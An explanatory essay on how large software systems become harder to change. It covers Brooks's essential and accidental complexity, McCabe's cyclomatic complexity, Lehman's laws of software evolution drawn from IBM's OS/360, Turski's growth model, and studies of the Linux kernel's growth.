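# Growing complexity and diminishing returns in large software systems

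## What it means for software to become harder to change

Software maintenance is the work of correcting, adapting and extending a program that people already use. For a large program, it can go on for decades. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, gave two reasons: users who like a program keep inventing new uses for it, and a successful program outlives the machine it was written for. Many programmers find that a program gets harder to change as it grows. Lehman's laws of software evolution, which began with a study of IBM's OS/360 operating system, state this as a general rule.

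Software has become harder to change when the same kind of change takes more work than it used to. That work includes finding the relevant code, understanding what it does, editing it, and checking that nothing else has broken. To check, programmers use a test suite, a collection of automatic tests that they run after each edit. If a change breaks something that worked before, the failure is called a regression. Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* reports, for example, that the developers of Linux 7.3 fixed a regression that had slowed down a common way of writing files to disk.

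In 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves used the phrase "complexity brake" for a wider version of the idea. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises it as the claim that the more we understand, the more complicated the next level becomes. For software, the claim is that each further improvement takes more effort as the system grows more complex, so progress slows. AI systems that design software might escape this slowdown if it only reflects how little one person can keep in mind and how badly large groups coordinate, but not if it holds for every complex engineered system.

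### Size, paths and coupling

The usual measure of a program's size is lines of code, the number of lines in its source text. Lines are easy to count, and a project that keeps its old versions can count them back to its first year, but the total is a poor guide to how much program there is. Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits* reported that the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had 41.6 million lines during work on version 7.4. Only 31.4 million of those were code, and the rest were blank lines or comments. Software also generated a good part of the code. The driver for AMD's graphics chips had 6.05 million lines in Linux 7.0, about 4.4 million of them in automatically generated files, according to Root.cz's *AMDGPU s AMDKFD přesahují 6 miliónů řádků zdrojového kódu*.

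Published line counts for the same version can differ. ETN's *Linux-ydin paisuu yli 41 miljoonaan riviin* reports 40.4 million lines for Linux 7.2, while IlSoftware.it's *Linux 7.2 supera 43 milioni di righe* reports 43.9 million, though both cite the same counting program. Phoronix gives 41.0 million for the next version, so the kernel either grew by 0.6 million lines or shrank by 2.9 million, depending on which figure is used for 7.2. The lower figure is probably right, since it fits the counts for neighbouring versions. A growth curve drawn from mixed sources could therefore get even the direction of change wrong.

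Lines of code are a poor measure of work. In Linux 7.1, developers deleted old code for ISDN, amateur radio and other networking hardware, about 138,000 lines according to SoylentNews. This was useful maintenance, but measuring productivity in net lines written would count it as a large negative output.

McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, proposed to count decisions instead. His cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. It is easy to count by hand for a short function, which is a named piece of program that takes some inputs and returns a result:

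```
def fare(age, member):
    price = 10
    if age < 12: price = 5
    if member: price = price - 2
    return price
```

The function computes a fare of 10, or 5 for a child under twelve, and takes 2 off for members. It has two yes-or-no branches, and its cyclomatic complexity is the number of branches plus one, so 3. There are four routes through the function, one for each combination of child or adult and member or non-member. Only three are independent, because the route for a child member equals the route for a child non-member plus the route for an adult member, minus the route for an adult non-member. McCabe's general formula gives the same answer. In a diagram with a dot for each block of code and an arrow for each possible step from one block to another, the complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of dots, plus two, which here is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3.

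Changing the first test to `age < 12 or age > 65` raises the complexity to 4, since McCabe counts each condition separately, but the function still has five lines. Adding a hundred lines of plain arithmetic would leave the complexity unchanged. The line count also depends on layout, and the function would have seven lines if each `if` were spread over two. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) so pairs cyclomatic complexity with "logical lines", a count of statements that ignores layout.

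McCabe gave the example of a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive `if` statements. Its cyclomatic complexity is only 26, but it has as many as 33.5 million paths (2^25), and nobody would test more than a tiny fraction of them. He had project members keep each piece of code to a complexity of 10 or less, a limit he called reasonable but "not magical". He had little evidence that more complex code is less reliable. On one real-time graphics project, the ranking of 24 subroutines by complexity closely matched the staff's ranking by reliability, but the staff had picked those 24 because they were troublesome.

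Counts of lines and paths don't measure how the parts of a program depend on one another. A module is a part of a program that a programmer can write and change largely on its own. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part of a program forces changes in others. Suppose forty modules of a booking system use dates. If each reads the stored date directly, a new storage format forces forty edits. If all forty get their dates through one shared date module, the new format may need only one edit. The two designs can have the same cyclomatic complexity, because McCabe's figure for a collection of routines is the sum of their separate figures. Low complexity in every function therefore doesn't guarantee that a system is easy to change.

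Researchers have proposed dozens of other measures, but most of them largely track code size. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) tested 52 candidates on applications built around language models and found that 42 added nothing once it controlled for code size. This result covers only one type of application, but it helps explain why people still use line counts.

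### Essential and accidental complexity

None of these measures separates necessary complexity from unnecessary complexity. Brooks made that distinction in 1986, using "essential complexity" for difficulty inherent in the problem and "accidental complexity" for difficulty that tools and past choices add.

A payroll program has both accidental and essential complexity. A programmer who writes it in machine language has to keep track of bits, registers and disk channels, which have nothing to do with wages. This complexity is accidental, and high-level languages removed most of it; Brooks reports that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. The complexity of the tax rules is essential. The program has to apply the law of every place where the firm employs people, including all the thresholds and exceptions, and no redesign will shorten the tax code. Brooks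 saw that much of this outside complexity is arbitrary, the work of different people at different times, but he counted it as essential because the software has to conform to it.

The share of a programmer's time spent on accidental work limits the gains from better tools. If accidental work takes half of the time, removing all of it at most doubles output. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work takes at least nine-tenths of the time, and Brooks doubted that it still did.

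Brooks also argued that a program's complexity grows much faster than its size, because a larger program has more distinct parts and those parts interact, but he offered no measurement for this. Ten modules form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. How many of those pairs affect each other depends on coupling, and much of software design aims to keep that number down. Technical debt, meaning shortcuts and outdated design that make later changes slower or riskier, raises it. Such debt is accidental complexity in Brooks's sense, but a programmer who has to make a change this week must deal with it just as they must deal with essential complexity, such as the rules of the tax code.

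### Three different slowdowns

People who say that development slows as software grows may mean that the system grows more slowly, that each change takes more work, or that each programmer produces less. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others, as a simple example can show. Suppose a firm has ten programmers who each spend 800 hours a year changing one system and the rest of their time on meetings and support. If a change takes eight hours, each programmer makes 100 changes a year, and the system gains 1,000. That total can stand for the system's growth if the changes are all of similar size.

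| | Programmers | Hours each spends on changes | Hours per change | Changes per programmer | Changes to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 800 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Only growth slows | 5 | 800 | 8 | 100 | 500 |
| Only the cost of a change rises | 10 | 1,600 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Only output per programmer falls | 20 | 400 | 8 | 50 | 1,000 |

A system's growth rate, the effort each change takes, and output per programmer can each change while the other two stay the same. If half the staff leave and the rest work as before, only growth slows. If each change takes twice as many hours, but the firm relieves its programmers of other work so that each has twice as many hours for changes, growth and output per programmer stay the same. If the firm doubles its staff and the extra meetings halve the time each programmer has for changes, only output per programmer falls.

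The complexity brake is primarily a claim about hours per change, so line counts over time are only indirect evidence for it. Growth can stay steady while hours per change rise, as long as the owner keeps adding people or hours, and slowing growth may only mean that the owner has lost interest. Even a good record of hours per change needs careful reading, because programmers often make the easy changes first, and later changes may be harder regardless of the state of the code. A fair test compares the same kind of change at two ages of the system, but records that allow this are rare.

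### Where a rising cost could come from

If a system becomes harder to change, the cause could lie in the structure of the software, the limits of individual minds, or the organisation of many people. Brooks considered all three and treated structure as the root. In his account, complexity makes it hard to extend a program without side effects, hard for anyone to understand all its possible states, and hard for team members to communicate. That may be right, but side effects would trouble any programmer, human or not, while some of the other difficulties he lists, such as the damage done when experienced staff leave, depend on the programmers being people.

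If the structure is responsible, the extra work exists whoever does it. An author with perfect memory and no colleagues would still have to make forty edits where forty modules read the date directly. Very different authors working on the same growing code should therefore see the effort of changing it rise at about the same rate. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found a roughly similar pattern in "code smells", surface signs of poor design, in solutions to programming tasks. The smells increased with the complexity of the task for both human authors and language models, and there was no clear evidence that the gap between them depended on complexity. However, these were new solutions to benchmark tasks, which nobody then had to change. Language models also learn to program from human code, so they may have learned the pattern from it.

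If software becomes harder to change because of the limits of individual minds, the difficulty should depend on who is reading the code. A newcomer would face most of the increase, while a programmer with ten years on the system would notice little of it. A reader with a far larger memory might not experience it at all. The natural candidate is a coding agent, a language model that reads, edits, runs and tests code over many steps with little or no human input. However, a coding agent is also limited by its context window, the amount of text a language model can take into account at one time.

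Experiments have given mixed evidence on whether complex code is harder for language models to understand. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) asked two models for the exact result of running each of 300 short functions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's accuracy fell from 93.5% on the structurally simplest group to 52.8% on the most complex, and CodeLlama's fell from 87.0% to 47.2%. So the kind of complexity McCabe counted seems to hinder language models too. But both models are old by 2026 standards, and they had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. The most complex functions also all came from two collections of harder problems, which supplied none of the simplest functions, so something other than structure may explain part of the drop.

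Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used about 300 conventional properties of code, including length and cyclomatic complexity, to try to predict which programs a model would misjudge. The predictions scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, and their limited success came largely from length. A second predictor, trained on the raw code and its inputs and outputs, scored 0.86. The errors therefore have a pattern, but the traditional measures capture it only loosely, which suggests that part of the difficulty of reading code depends on the reader. The programs were all short, and the models only had to judge what they did, which is a different task from changing a system of a million lines.

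If the organisation makes software harder to change, the effort each change takes should depend on the number of people and how they divide the work, even where the code stays the same. Brooks's law, that adding people to a late project makes it later, is the best-known claim of this kind. Good evidence would be a very small group that keeps a system easy to change at a size where large teams find it hard, or a reorganisation that makes changes easier without touching the code.

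Coding agents provide only limited evidence about whether software becomes harder to change because of its structure or because of the limits of the people working on it. An agent whose context window is smaller than the program can lose track of parts of it, much as a forgetful programmer does, and a hundred agents working on one program have to avoid undoing each other's edits, as people do. If agents slow down as their code grows, the cause may be the structure or their own versions of these human limits. It would be more informative if agents did *not* slow down on a system that had slowed its human programmers, because a difficulty that the structure creates for everyone should have slowed the agents too.

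## IBM's OS/360 and Lehman's laws of software evolution

OS/360 was the operating system of IBM's System/360 mainframe computers. In 1968 Meir Lehman, then a researcher at IBM, began studying how the company's programmers worked and how they might work better. IBM kept his 1969 report confidential and, according to *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), changed none of its practices in response. Lehman then analysed the release history of OS/360 with his colleague L. A. Belady, and found the system's growth so regular that he began to write of "laws". He had three laws in 1974 and eight by 1996.

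### What the release history recorded

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, used records of more than twenty releases. The records gave each release's date, the size of the system in modules, and the number of modules programmers had "handled", meaning worked on in any way, since the previous release. They excluded the first release, because no outside users had yet reported faults, and another outside the main line of development, which left 21 sets of observations.

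The figures jumped about from one release to the next, but the averages were smooth. OS/360 gained about 200 modules per release, so its size followed a nearly straight line when plotted against release number. Plotted against the calendar, growth slowed, because the releases came further and further apart. Programmers handled about 11 modules a day throughout, in spite of large changes in staffing, methods and tools. Meanwhile the share of all modules that they handled for each release rose steeply. Putting the fitted curves together gives a rough picture of an early and a late release:

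| | Release 5 | Release 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules in the system | 1,760 | 4,760 |
| Share of modules handled | 17% | 62% |
| Modules handled | about 300 | about 2,950 |
| Modules gained | 200 | 200 |
| Modules handled per module gained | 1.5 | 15 |
| Days needed at 11 modules a day | 27 | 268 |

Belady and Lehman measured complexity by the share of modules handled in each release, reasoning that a change spreads to more modules in a tangled system than in a well-structured one. They called the measure "clearly inadequate", and it has a serious flaw. If programmers handle 11 modules a day, longer gaps between releases raise the share even when each change touches no more modules than before.

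The rise in modules handled per module gained is harder to explain away. On the fitted curves, the same net growth required handling about ten times as many modules at release 20 as at release 5, which is the closest these data come to measuring the complexity brake. But a one-line edit and a complete rewrite both count as one module handled, so the count doesn't measure hours of work. The kind of work may also have changed, because an old system with many users has more faults to repair and more hardware to support, and much of that work adds no modules.

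### The eight laws

Lehman at first applied his laws only to "large" programs, but two programs of similar size could behave differently. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980), he therefore sorted programs by their relation to the world. An S-type program, such as a routine that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, has a complete specification and is correct if it meets it. A P-type program deals with a problem that is easy to state but impractical to solve exactly, such as choosing the best move in chess. An E-type program carries out or supports a human activity, such as running a payroll or controlling air traffic. Using the program changes the activity, so people then want the program to do something different.

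The laws cover only E-type programs. Lehman, in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, set out all eight in 1996:

| Law | First stated | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | 1974 | Users become less and less satisfied with a program unless someone keeps adapting it. |
| II. Increasing complexity | 1974 | Changes make a program more complex unless someone works to prevent it. |
| III. Self-regulation | 1974 | Growth varies from release to release but follows a smooth long-term trend. |
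| IV. Conservation of organisational stability | 1978 | The rate of useful work on a program stays about the same throughout its life. |
| V. Conservation of familiarity | 1978 | The need to stay familiar with a program limits how much each release can change. |
| VI. Continuing growth | 1991 | A program has to gain functions to keep its users satisfied. |
| VII. Declining quality | 1996 | A program seems to get worse unless someone adapts it to changes in its surroundings. |
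| VIII. Feedback system | 1996 | The people and organisations that change a program form a feedback system with many loops. |

Some of the laws' dates are uncertain. Lehman traced the laws on work rate and familiarity to a 1980 paper, but Herraiz and colleagues found both in a 1978 paper. The growth law first appeared in a footnote in 1991 and got its full wording in 1996.

Of Lehman's laws, the law of increasing complexity is the closest to the complexity brake. In 1974 Lehman wrote of "entropy", meaning disorder in the program's structure. Programmers make each change for its own reasons, on top of all the earlier ones, and coupling rises as unplanned dependencies build up between the parts. Programmers can resist this by tidying the structure and keeping the documentation up to date, but that leaves less time for new functions. Lehman concluded that growth slows either way.

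Belady and Lehman had a simple model for this choice, in which every hour of new development creates a need for some tidying. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week, and four hours of new work call for one hour of tidying. It can spend 80 hours on new work and keep the structure as it is. If the program later needs an hour of tidying for every hour of new work, only 50 hours are left for new work, even though the team has neglected nothing. A team that skips the tidying can spend all 100 hours on new work at first, but the neglected structure later makes all its work slower. For a team that keeps up with the tidying, growth slows only if the need for tidying rises as the program ages, and the model does not specify whether it does.

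Lehman considered the work-rate law the most counterintuitive of the eight, because managers generally believe they set a project's pace by deciding how many people work on it. He argued that the supply of skilled people, the trade unions and the state of the program all limit what managers can do, and that extra staff may even reduce output, as Brooks had argued. The evidence was the steady rate of 11 modules a day. In *The Characteristics of Large Systems*, a 1979 chapter, Belady and Lehman reported flat rates for four more systems, including about six modules a day for IBM's smaller operating system DOS and eight for a military stock-control system. If programmers can handle only a limited number of modules a day, and each added module takes more handling, growth has to slow.

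However, they judged the rate from a running total of modules handled, which smooths out a good deal of variation. The 1976 paper noted that the OS/360 rate may have been lower at the beginning and the end, and that an S-shaped curve fitted better than a straight line.

The familiarity law came from another regularity in the OS/360 data. Only three releases added more than about 400 modules. After the first, IBM had to put out an unplanned clean-up release. The other two came late and performed poorly, and after release 20, the system split into at least two. The limit of 400 hardly changed in almost a decade. Lehman argued that everyone involved has to learn what a release changes before they can work well with it, and that problems appear quickly once a release exceeds a certain size. The limit would then depend on how fast people learn. Three bad releases are weak evidence, though, and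 an unusually large release may have failed because the programmers rushed it.

The meaning of the familiarity law, Lehman's fifth, also changed. In the 1978 version, growth per release has a safe maximum, while in the 1980 version, the content of releases is constant on average. Two researchers who test "the fifth law" may therefore be testing different claims.

### Turski's inverse-square model

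In 1996 Władysław Turski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, proposed a formula for growth under rising complexity. If S(i) is the size in modules at release i, and E is the effort that goes into each release, then

S(i+1) = S(i) + E/S(i)²

Suppose a program of 100 modules gains 10 in one release. The effort, E, is then 10 × 100², or 100,000. At 200 modules, the same effort adds 2.5 modules, and at 400 it adds about 0.6.

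The long-run curve follows if the release number i is treated as continuous. The growth rate is then dS/di = E/S², so S² dS = E di, and integrating both sides gives

S(i)³ = S(0)³ + 3E·i

Once the program is much larger than it was at the start, its size is roughly the cube root of 3E·i, so each release adds 3E to the cube of the size. Doubling from S to 2S raises the cube by 7S³, which takes 7S³/(3E) releases. Doubling again to 4S raises it by 56S³, which takes eight times as many releases. In the example, the program needs about 23 releases to grow from 100 modules to 200, about 187 more to reach 400, and almost 1,500 more to reach 800.

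The square in the formula corresponds to a strong assumption: any module may interact with any other, so the effort of adding one grows in proportion to the number of pairs. But a new module forms pairs only with the modules that already exist. If programmers had to check only those pairs, the effort would grow in proportion to the system's size, and each doubling in size would take four times as many releases as the last. If good design limited each new module to a handful of connections, the effort of adding it need not rise at all. Growth would then be linear, and each doubling would take only twice as many releases as the last.

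Lehman reported that the formula closely fitted the growth of a banking system from the British firm Logica over just over twenty releases. Turski could also estimate E from the first few releases and predict later sizes fairly well. But twenty-odd releases are too few to distinguish a cube-root curve from other curves that flatten.

The formula assumes equal effort for each release, but OS/360's later releases took far more work, so its steady gain of 200 modules per release does not by itself contradict the formula. Between releases 5 and 20, the square of the system's size rose about sevenfold, which implies about seven times the effort for the same gain. Handling rose about tenfold, which is fairly good agreement given how crude both figures are.

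### How the laws have fared

Belady and Lehman warned that extreme care was needed with only 21 observations. They had seen similar trends in a second, smaller operating system and had preliminary data from another organisation. But this was little evidence for general laws, and Lehman admitted twenty years later that "a strong intuition" had played a part in his choice of the word "laws".

M. J. Lawrence re-examined the evidence statistically in 1982. Herraiz and colleagues report that his data supported continuing change and increasing complexity, but not smooth growth, the constant work rate or conservation of familiarity. Lehman took Lawrence to be objecting that the original analysis was not statistically significant, and called this a misunderstanding. He wrote that he had never claimed to derive the laws from statistics, and could not have done so because even the best-documented system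 had only about twenty data points. He treated the curves as clues, to be read together with what he knew about how programmers work. This is a fair defence of the laws as hypotheses, but it also means that the OS/360 curves do not prove them.

Much more data became available with open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. Herraiz and colleagues list nine entries for the main studies that tested the laws on such programs. Counting partial results, and counting one study on both sides of the familiarity law because its findings were mixed, their list comes out as follows:

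| Law | Entries in favour | Entries against |
|---|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | 9 | 0 |
| II. Increasing complexity | 1 | 8 |
| III. Self-regulation | 3 | 5 |
| IV. Conservation of organisational stability | 2 | 7 |
| V. Conservation of familiarity | 3 | 5 |
| VI. Continuing growth | 9 | 0 |
| VII. Declining quality | 1 | 3 |
| VIII. Feedback system | 1 | 1 |

The two unanimous results are weaker evidence than they look, because researchers who study evolution pick programs with many releases, and such programs have changed almost by definition. The eight entries against increasing complexity are also weaker than they look. Several cover the same program, the Linux kernel, whose growth had sped up. Five of the eight relied only on size and growth rates, and treated superlinear growth (growth that speeds up over time) as a contradiction of the law. But new contributors can make a program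 grow faster even as each change takes more work. The review's conclusion that later changes are no harder than earlier ones therefore goes beyond the evidence. Superlinear growth is, however, strong evidence against a constant work rate. The one entry in favour of increasing complexity was a qualitative assessment without measurements.

A critic on the blog Shape of Code argues that Lehman's laws have not held up against more data. That seems right for the law of constant work rate but too harsh for the laws of continuing change and growth, even if those are easy to satisfy.

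Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou (2016), in *Studying the evolution of PHP web applications*, tracked complexity in 30 open-source projects written in PHP, a language for building websites. The projects ranged from a forum program of about 1,000 lines to a framework of 326,000, and included the publishing system WordPress. The results clearly supported Lehman's law of continuing growth, but not his law of increasing complexity. Cyclomatic complexity per line of code fell in 12 projects, rose in 6, and showed no clear trend in the other 12. They divided by lines because the total goes up almost whenever someone adds code. However, cyclomatic complexity does not measure coupling, which is the basis of Lehman's explanation.

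The PHP projects also differed from OS/360 in the time between releases, which lengthened in only seven of them, shortened in two, and showed no clear trend in the rest. Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou tested the feedback law by comparing each project's growth rate with the rate implied by Turski's cube-root curve, and concluded that the law did not hold. They found the laws on self-regulation, work rate and familiarity confirmed, but without statistical significance. To test self-regulation, they looked for a trend in how much each release added, found none in 27 of the 30 projects, and took this as support. But some projects had so few releases that the absence of a trend is weak evidence of steady growth.

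When complexity per line fell, Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou pointed out that Lehman had allowed for this where maintainers take care. The clause "unless work is done" makes the law hard to test, because such work could explain any fall in complexity. To contradict the law, researchers would also need a record of how much effort went into refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). In the 1990s, Lehman's own research project, FEAST, found support for the other seven laws but lacked the data to confirm this one.

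In their 1979 chapter, Belady and Lehman predicted that maintaining a growing system's structure would take an ever larger share of maintenance effort, until replacing the system became cheaper. A program that kept growing while its complexity and the share of effort spent on refactoring stayed steady would contradict this prediction. Testing it requires data on how programmers divided their hours, but the studies in the review measured size, complexity and defects.

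### Lehman's feedback explanation

Some critics objected that the regularities came from human behaviour, which people can alter, or from IBM's habits in the 1970s. Lehman answered that they came from many people acting within an organisation, for reasons of psychology and management. He considered "law" a reasonable word because software engineers can't change those causes. In response to the objection about IBM, he pointed to the Logica banking system, which another company had built decades later and whose growth curve looked much like that of OS/360. When the first Linux study found accelerating growth, he called it an anomaly and objected that the study had counted lines instead of modules. Herraiz and colleagues note that later comparisons, some covering thousands of programs, found the two measures of size comparable.

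Lehman's explanation was feedback. When users and managers push for more functions, the program grows faster, and design, testing and documentation suffer. Faults accumulate, the next release consists mostly of repairs, and growth slows until the pressure builds again. This would explain why OS/360's growth fluctuated around a straight line. Lehman thought feedback also explained why better languages and tools had helped large projects so little. In an engineered system with negative feedback, improving one component barely changes the overall output, because the rest of the loop compensates. A faster way to write code might likewise achieve little if managers, testers and users all responded as before.

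Feedback is a plausible explanation for the ripple, but Lehman had little direct evidence of the feedback loops. He and three colleagues met for two years to look for them. They could easily think up examples in a typical firm but found it hard to find any in real projects.

### Code, people or organisation

Lehman never settled on one cause. In 1976 Belady and Lehman wrote that they couldn't tell whether to look for improvements in the human organisation, the management or the program. They suspected that communication was a major problem, and that dividing the program better might reduce the need to communicate. They attributed the limit of 400 modules to the program and the organisation together, because it had persisted despite better languages, better tools and more experienced staff.

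The 1979 chapter puts more weight on people. It defines a large program as one that a single person cannot fully understand, so several people have to share the work and communicate. This becomes much harder at around eight people, when a second level of management appears. Whether a program is large therefore depends on the programmer. If a designer could understand all of OS/360 at once, it would be a small program for that designer, and most of the problems the chapter describes would not arise.

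Software becomes more complex as dependencies accumulate between modules in the code. Belady and Lehman thought their results might also apply to other complex technology, economies and living organisms, but they offered no data for this. Their suggestion is close to the idea that growing complexity slows all complex systems.

S. S. Pirzada's 1988 doctoral thesis, as Herraiz and colleagues describe it, gives some evidence on whether organisation matters. Pirzada followed three branches of Unix: the original research version at Bell Labs, the academic version at Berkeley, and a commercially supported one. Only the commercial branch's growth slowed as Lehman's laws predict. The research branch grew rapidly, and the Berkeley branch accelerated. Since all three descended from the same program, the difference probably lay in how people worked on it, and Pirzada blamed commercial pressure for both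 the slower growth and the deteriorating structure. But he compared how fast the branches grew, so the faster ones may simply have had more people, or people who were freer to add what they liked.

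## The Linux kernel as a test of Lehman's laws

Lehman based his first laws on 21 observations of one company's product. The Linux kernel allowed a much larger test, because anyone can download and measure the code of every version since 1.0, which Linus Torvalds released in March 1994. Godfrey and Tu (2000), in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, measured the kernel's growth over its first six years and expected to find it slowing. Many of the kernel's programmers were unpaid volunteers, and it is hard to persuade volunteers to test systematically or restructure old code, the kind of work that Lehman thought a growing program needs. Volunteers on another large project, the programming language Perl, had recently begun a massive redesign because they found the existing code almost unmaintainable.

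### Faster growth instead of slower

Godfrey and Tu measured 96 versions of the kernel. They counted lines of code with and without comments, source files, functions and the size of the compressed download. Torvalds published two series of versions in parallel, a "development" series for new features and a "stable" series mostly for repairs, so Godfrey and Tu plotted size against the date instead of the release number. The development series grew superlinearly on every measure. The kernel had 165,000 lines at version 1.0 and about 2.2 million in January 2000.

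Leaving out comments and blank lines, they fitted this curve to the development versions, where t is the number of days since version 1.0:

size = 0.21·t² + 252·t + 90,055

The curve fit the data very closely, with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its slope is 0.42·t + 252, so the kernel gained about 250 lines a day at first and about 1,150 a day by January 2000, when the curve gives a total of about 1.6 million lines. If the kernel had followed the cube-root curve of Turski's inverse-square model from its first year onwards, with the same effort each year, it would have reached only about 370,000 lines by then.

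Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005), in *Evolution and Growth in Large Libre Software Projects*, repeated Godfrey and Tu's study with 580 versions and counted 4.1 million lines in December 2004. This was close to the 4.3 million lines that Godfrey and Tu's curve gives when extended to that date. Robles and colleagues thought growth had accelerated further because the t² coefficient in their own fitted curve was 0.26 instead of 0.21, but the rest of their formula differed too, so the larger coefficient alone did not show faster growth.

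In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, Israeli and Feitelson measured 810 versions from 1994 to 2008. They found superlinear growth until version 2.5 and growth closer to linear from version 2.6, which appeared in December 2003. They also concluded that Torvalds had been wrong in 1999 when he predicted a slowdown, which he expected not because of complexity but because the kernel would eventually have most of the functions it needed.

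Over a longer period, the yearly gain has kept rising. The table counts all lines, including comments and blanks. Its figures come from Godfrey and Tu, Linux Today (for 2017) and Phoronix (for version 7.4).

| Version | Date | Total lines | Average gain per year since the previous row | Time to double at that percentage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March 1994 | 0.165 million | | |
| 2.3.39 | January 2000 | 2.2 million | 0.35 million | 1.6 years |
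| 4.12 | July 2017 | 24.2 million | 1.3 million | 5 years |
| 7.4, in development | 2026 | 41.6 million | 1.9 million | 12 years |

The first two counts cover only C source files, while the later ones probably cover more kinds of file, so the gain between 2000 and 2017 is somewhat too high. The kernel gains more lines each year than it used to, but those lines are a shrinking percentage of the whole. That percentage would also shrink in a program that gained the same number of lines every year, so its fall is not a sign of the complexity brake.

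### Device drivers and the core

Godfrey and Tu then looked at where the kernel had grown. Device drivers, which operate particular hardware such as a network card, made up more than 60% of the kernel by 2000 and were its fastest-growing part. Much of the rest was code for particular types of processor, which outside teams often contributed in large batches, as IBM did with support for its S/390 mainframes. The core that runs on every machine, including memory management, was a small part of the total.

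A driver takes a standard request, such as "send this packet", and turns it into the steps that one device needs. It can be long and complicated, but it has little to do with other drivers. Someone writing a driver for a new network card doesn't need to understand the code for sound cards. In Turski's model, a new module may interact with every existing one, but a new driver interacts mainly with the core. The effort of adding a driver therefore doesn't have to rise with the number of existing drivers. Each compiled kernel also included only 15% to 50% of the source files, so the total size overstates how complicated the running system was.

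Robles and colleagues added an important detail. Most groups of drivers grew roughly linearly, but the number of groups kept rising, and the sum was superlinear. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose n groups each add g lines a day, and k new groups start each day on average. After t days there are n + k·t groups, which together add g·(n + k·t) lines a day, so the total gain is

g·n·t + ½·g·k·t²

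This has the same form as Godfrey and Tu's curve. Matching the two gives g·n = 252 and g·k = 0.42, so the number of groups would have to increase by n every 600 days, reaching about four and a half times its starting value by January 2000. Real groups differ in size and pace, but the example shows that growth can be superlinear without any group speeding up or anyone's work becoming easier.

Drivers account for only part of the superlinear growth, though. Robles and colleagues also found it in the file-system, networking and processor-specific code, and even in two parts of the core. These core parts were small, but Lehman's argument about entanglement should apply most strongly there.

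Drivers also depend on the core, even if they hardly depend on each other. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) reports that Kees Cook introduced a new interface for `kmalloc`, the function that kernel code uses to reserve memory, and changed thousands of places that call it. Such a change requires more edits as the number of drivers grows. However, one developer made most of these edits within a single release, and a simple edit repeated thousands of times may take less work than one difficult edit.

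Old drivers are a burden too. Godfrey and Tu noted that developers tended to keep them in case someone still owned the hardware. By 2026 developers were removing some of them, which Igalia's *Linux 7.1 Released* (2026) describes as part of an ongoing cleanup of old and unmaintained code.

### Why the average function became simpler

Israeli and Feitelson also measured cyclomatic complexity. The kernel's total rose with its size, but the average per function fell. The median function had a complexity of 4 in 1994 and 2 from 2003 onwards. The share of functions above McCabe's suggested limit of 10 fell from 15% to about 8%.

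Most of this fall came from new functions, which tended to be small. Suppose a program has 100 functions with an average complexity of 7, and programmers add 100 more with an average of 3. The overall average drops to 5, although nobody has simplified the old code. Israeli and Feitelson also reported that a combined index of maintainability improved, but that index uses averages per function, so adding small functions improves it too.

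Meanwhile, the number of very complex functions rose sharply. Version 1.0 had 15 functions with a complexity of 50 or more, version 2.4 had 250, and version 2.6 had 400. They were still less than 0.6% of all functions, and the most extreme were mostly in drivers and processor-specific code. Many consisted of a long list of cases, one for each request that a device might receive. Such a function can have a huge number of paths and still be fairly easy to extend, because a new request only requires one more case.

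Some of the improvement did come from deliberate work. The most complex function in the data set, `sys32_ioctl`, reached a complexity of almost 600. Programmers then replaced its list of cases with a table, and its complexity fell to 6. The table still had to cover the same requests, so the drop greatly exaggerates how much simpler the job became. But Israeli and Feitelson thought the table was easier to understand and maintain, which seems right.

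Israeli and Feitelson did not measure coupling. They thought earlier studies of coupling in Linux could have missed many dependencies, because C code can access shared data indirectly. This is a serious gap, because Lehman's explanation depends on coupling.

### Growth in other open-source programs

Linux's growth was unusual. Robles and colleagues also measured three related operating-system kernels, FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD. FreeBSD grew superlinearly until 2000, but over the whole period both it and NetBSD grew almost linearly. OpenBSD also grew almost linearly until 2001. It grew most slowly, probably because its developers audit code strictly for security. Godfrey and Tu similarly noted that FreeBSD's developers examined contributions more carefully than Linux's developers did and supported fewer devices. A project's growth therefore depends partly on how much code its owners are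 willing to accept.

Of 18 other large open-source programs, 16 grew linearly or nearly so. The email program Evolution, one of the two exceptions, grew superlinearly after a company assigned several developers to it, then slowed roughly as Turski's model predicts, and shrank at least twice when programmers restructured it. The image editor GIMP stagnated after about 2000, partly because developers had moved most new work into separate modules outside the main program. Any line count would show this move as a slowdown, even if the work was going well.

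Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016), in *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*, studied a much larger sample of 404 million lines, about 358 million of them open-source. For each project they used only its starting size, its final size and the number of years between them. If a program grows from S₀ to S in r years, its yearly growth factor is (S/S₀)^(1/r). The median was 1.21, or 21% growth a year, which they describe as doubling about every 42 months.

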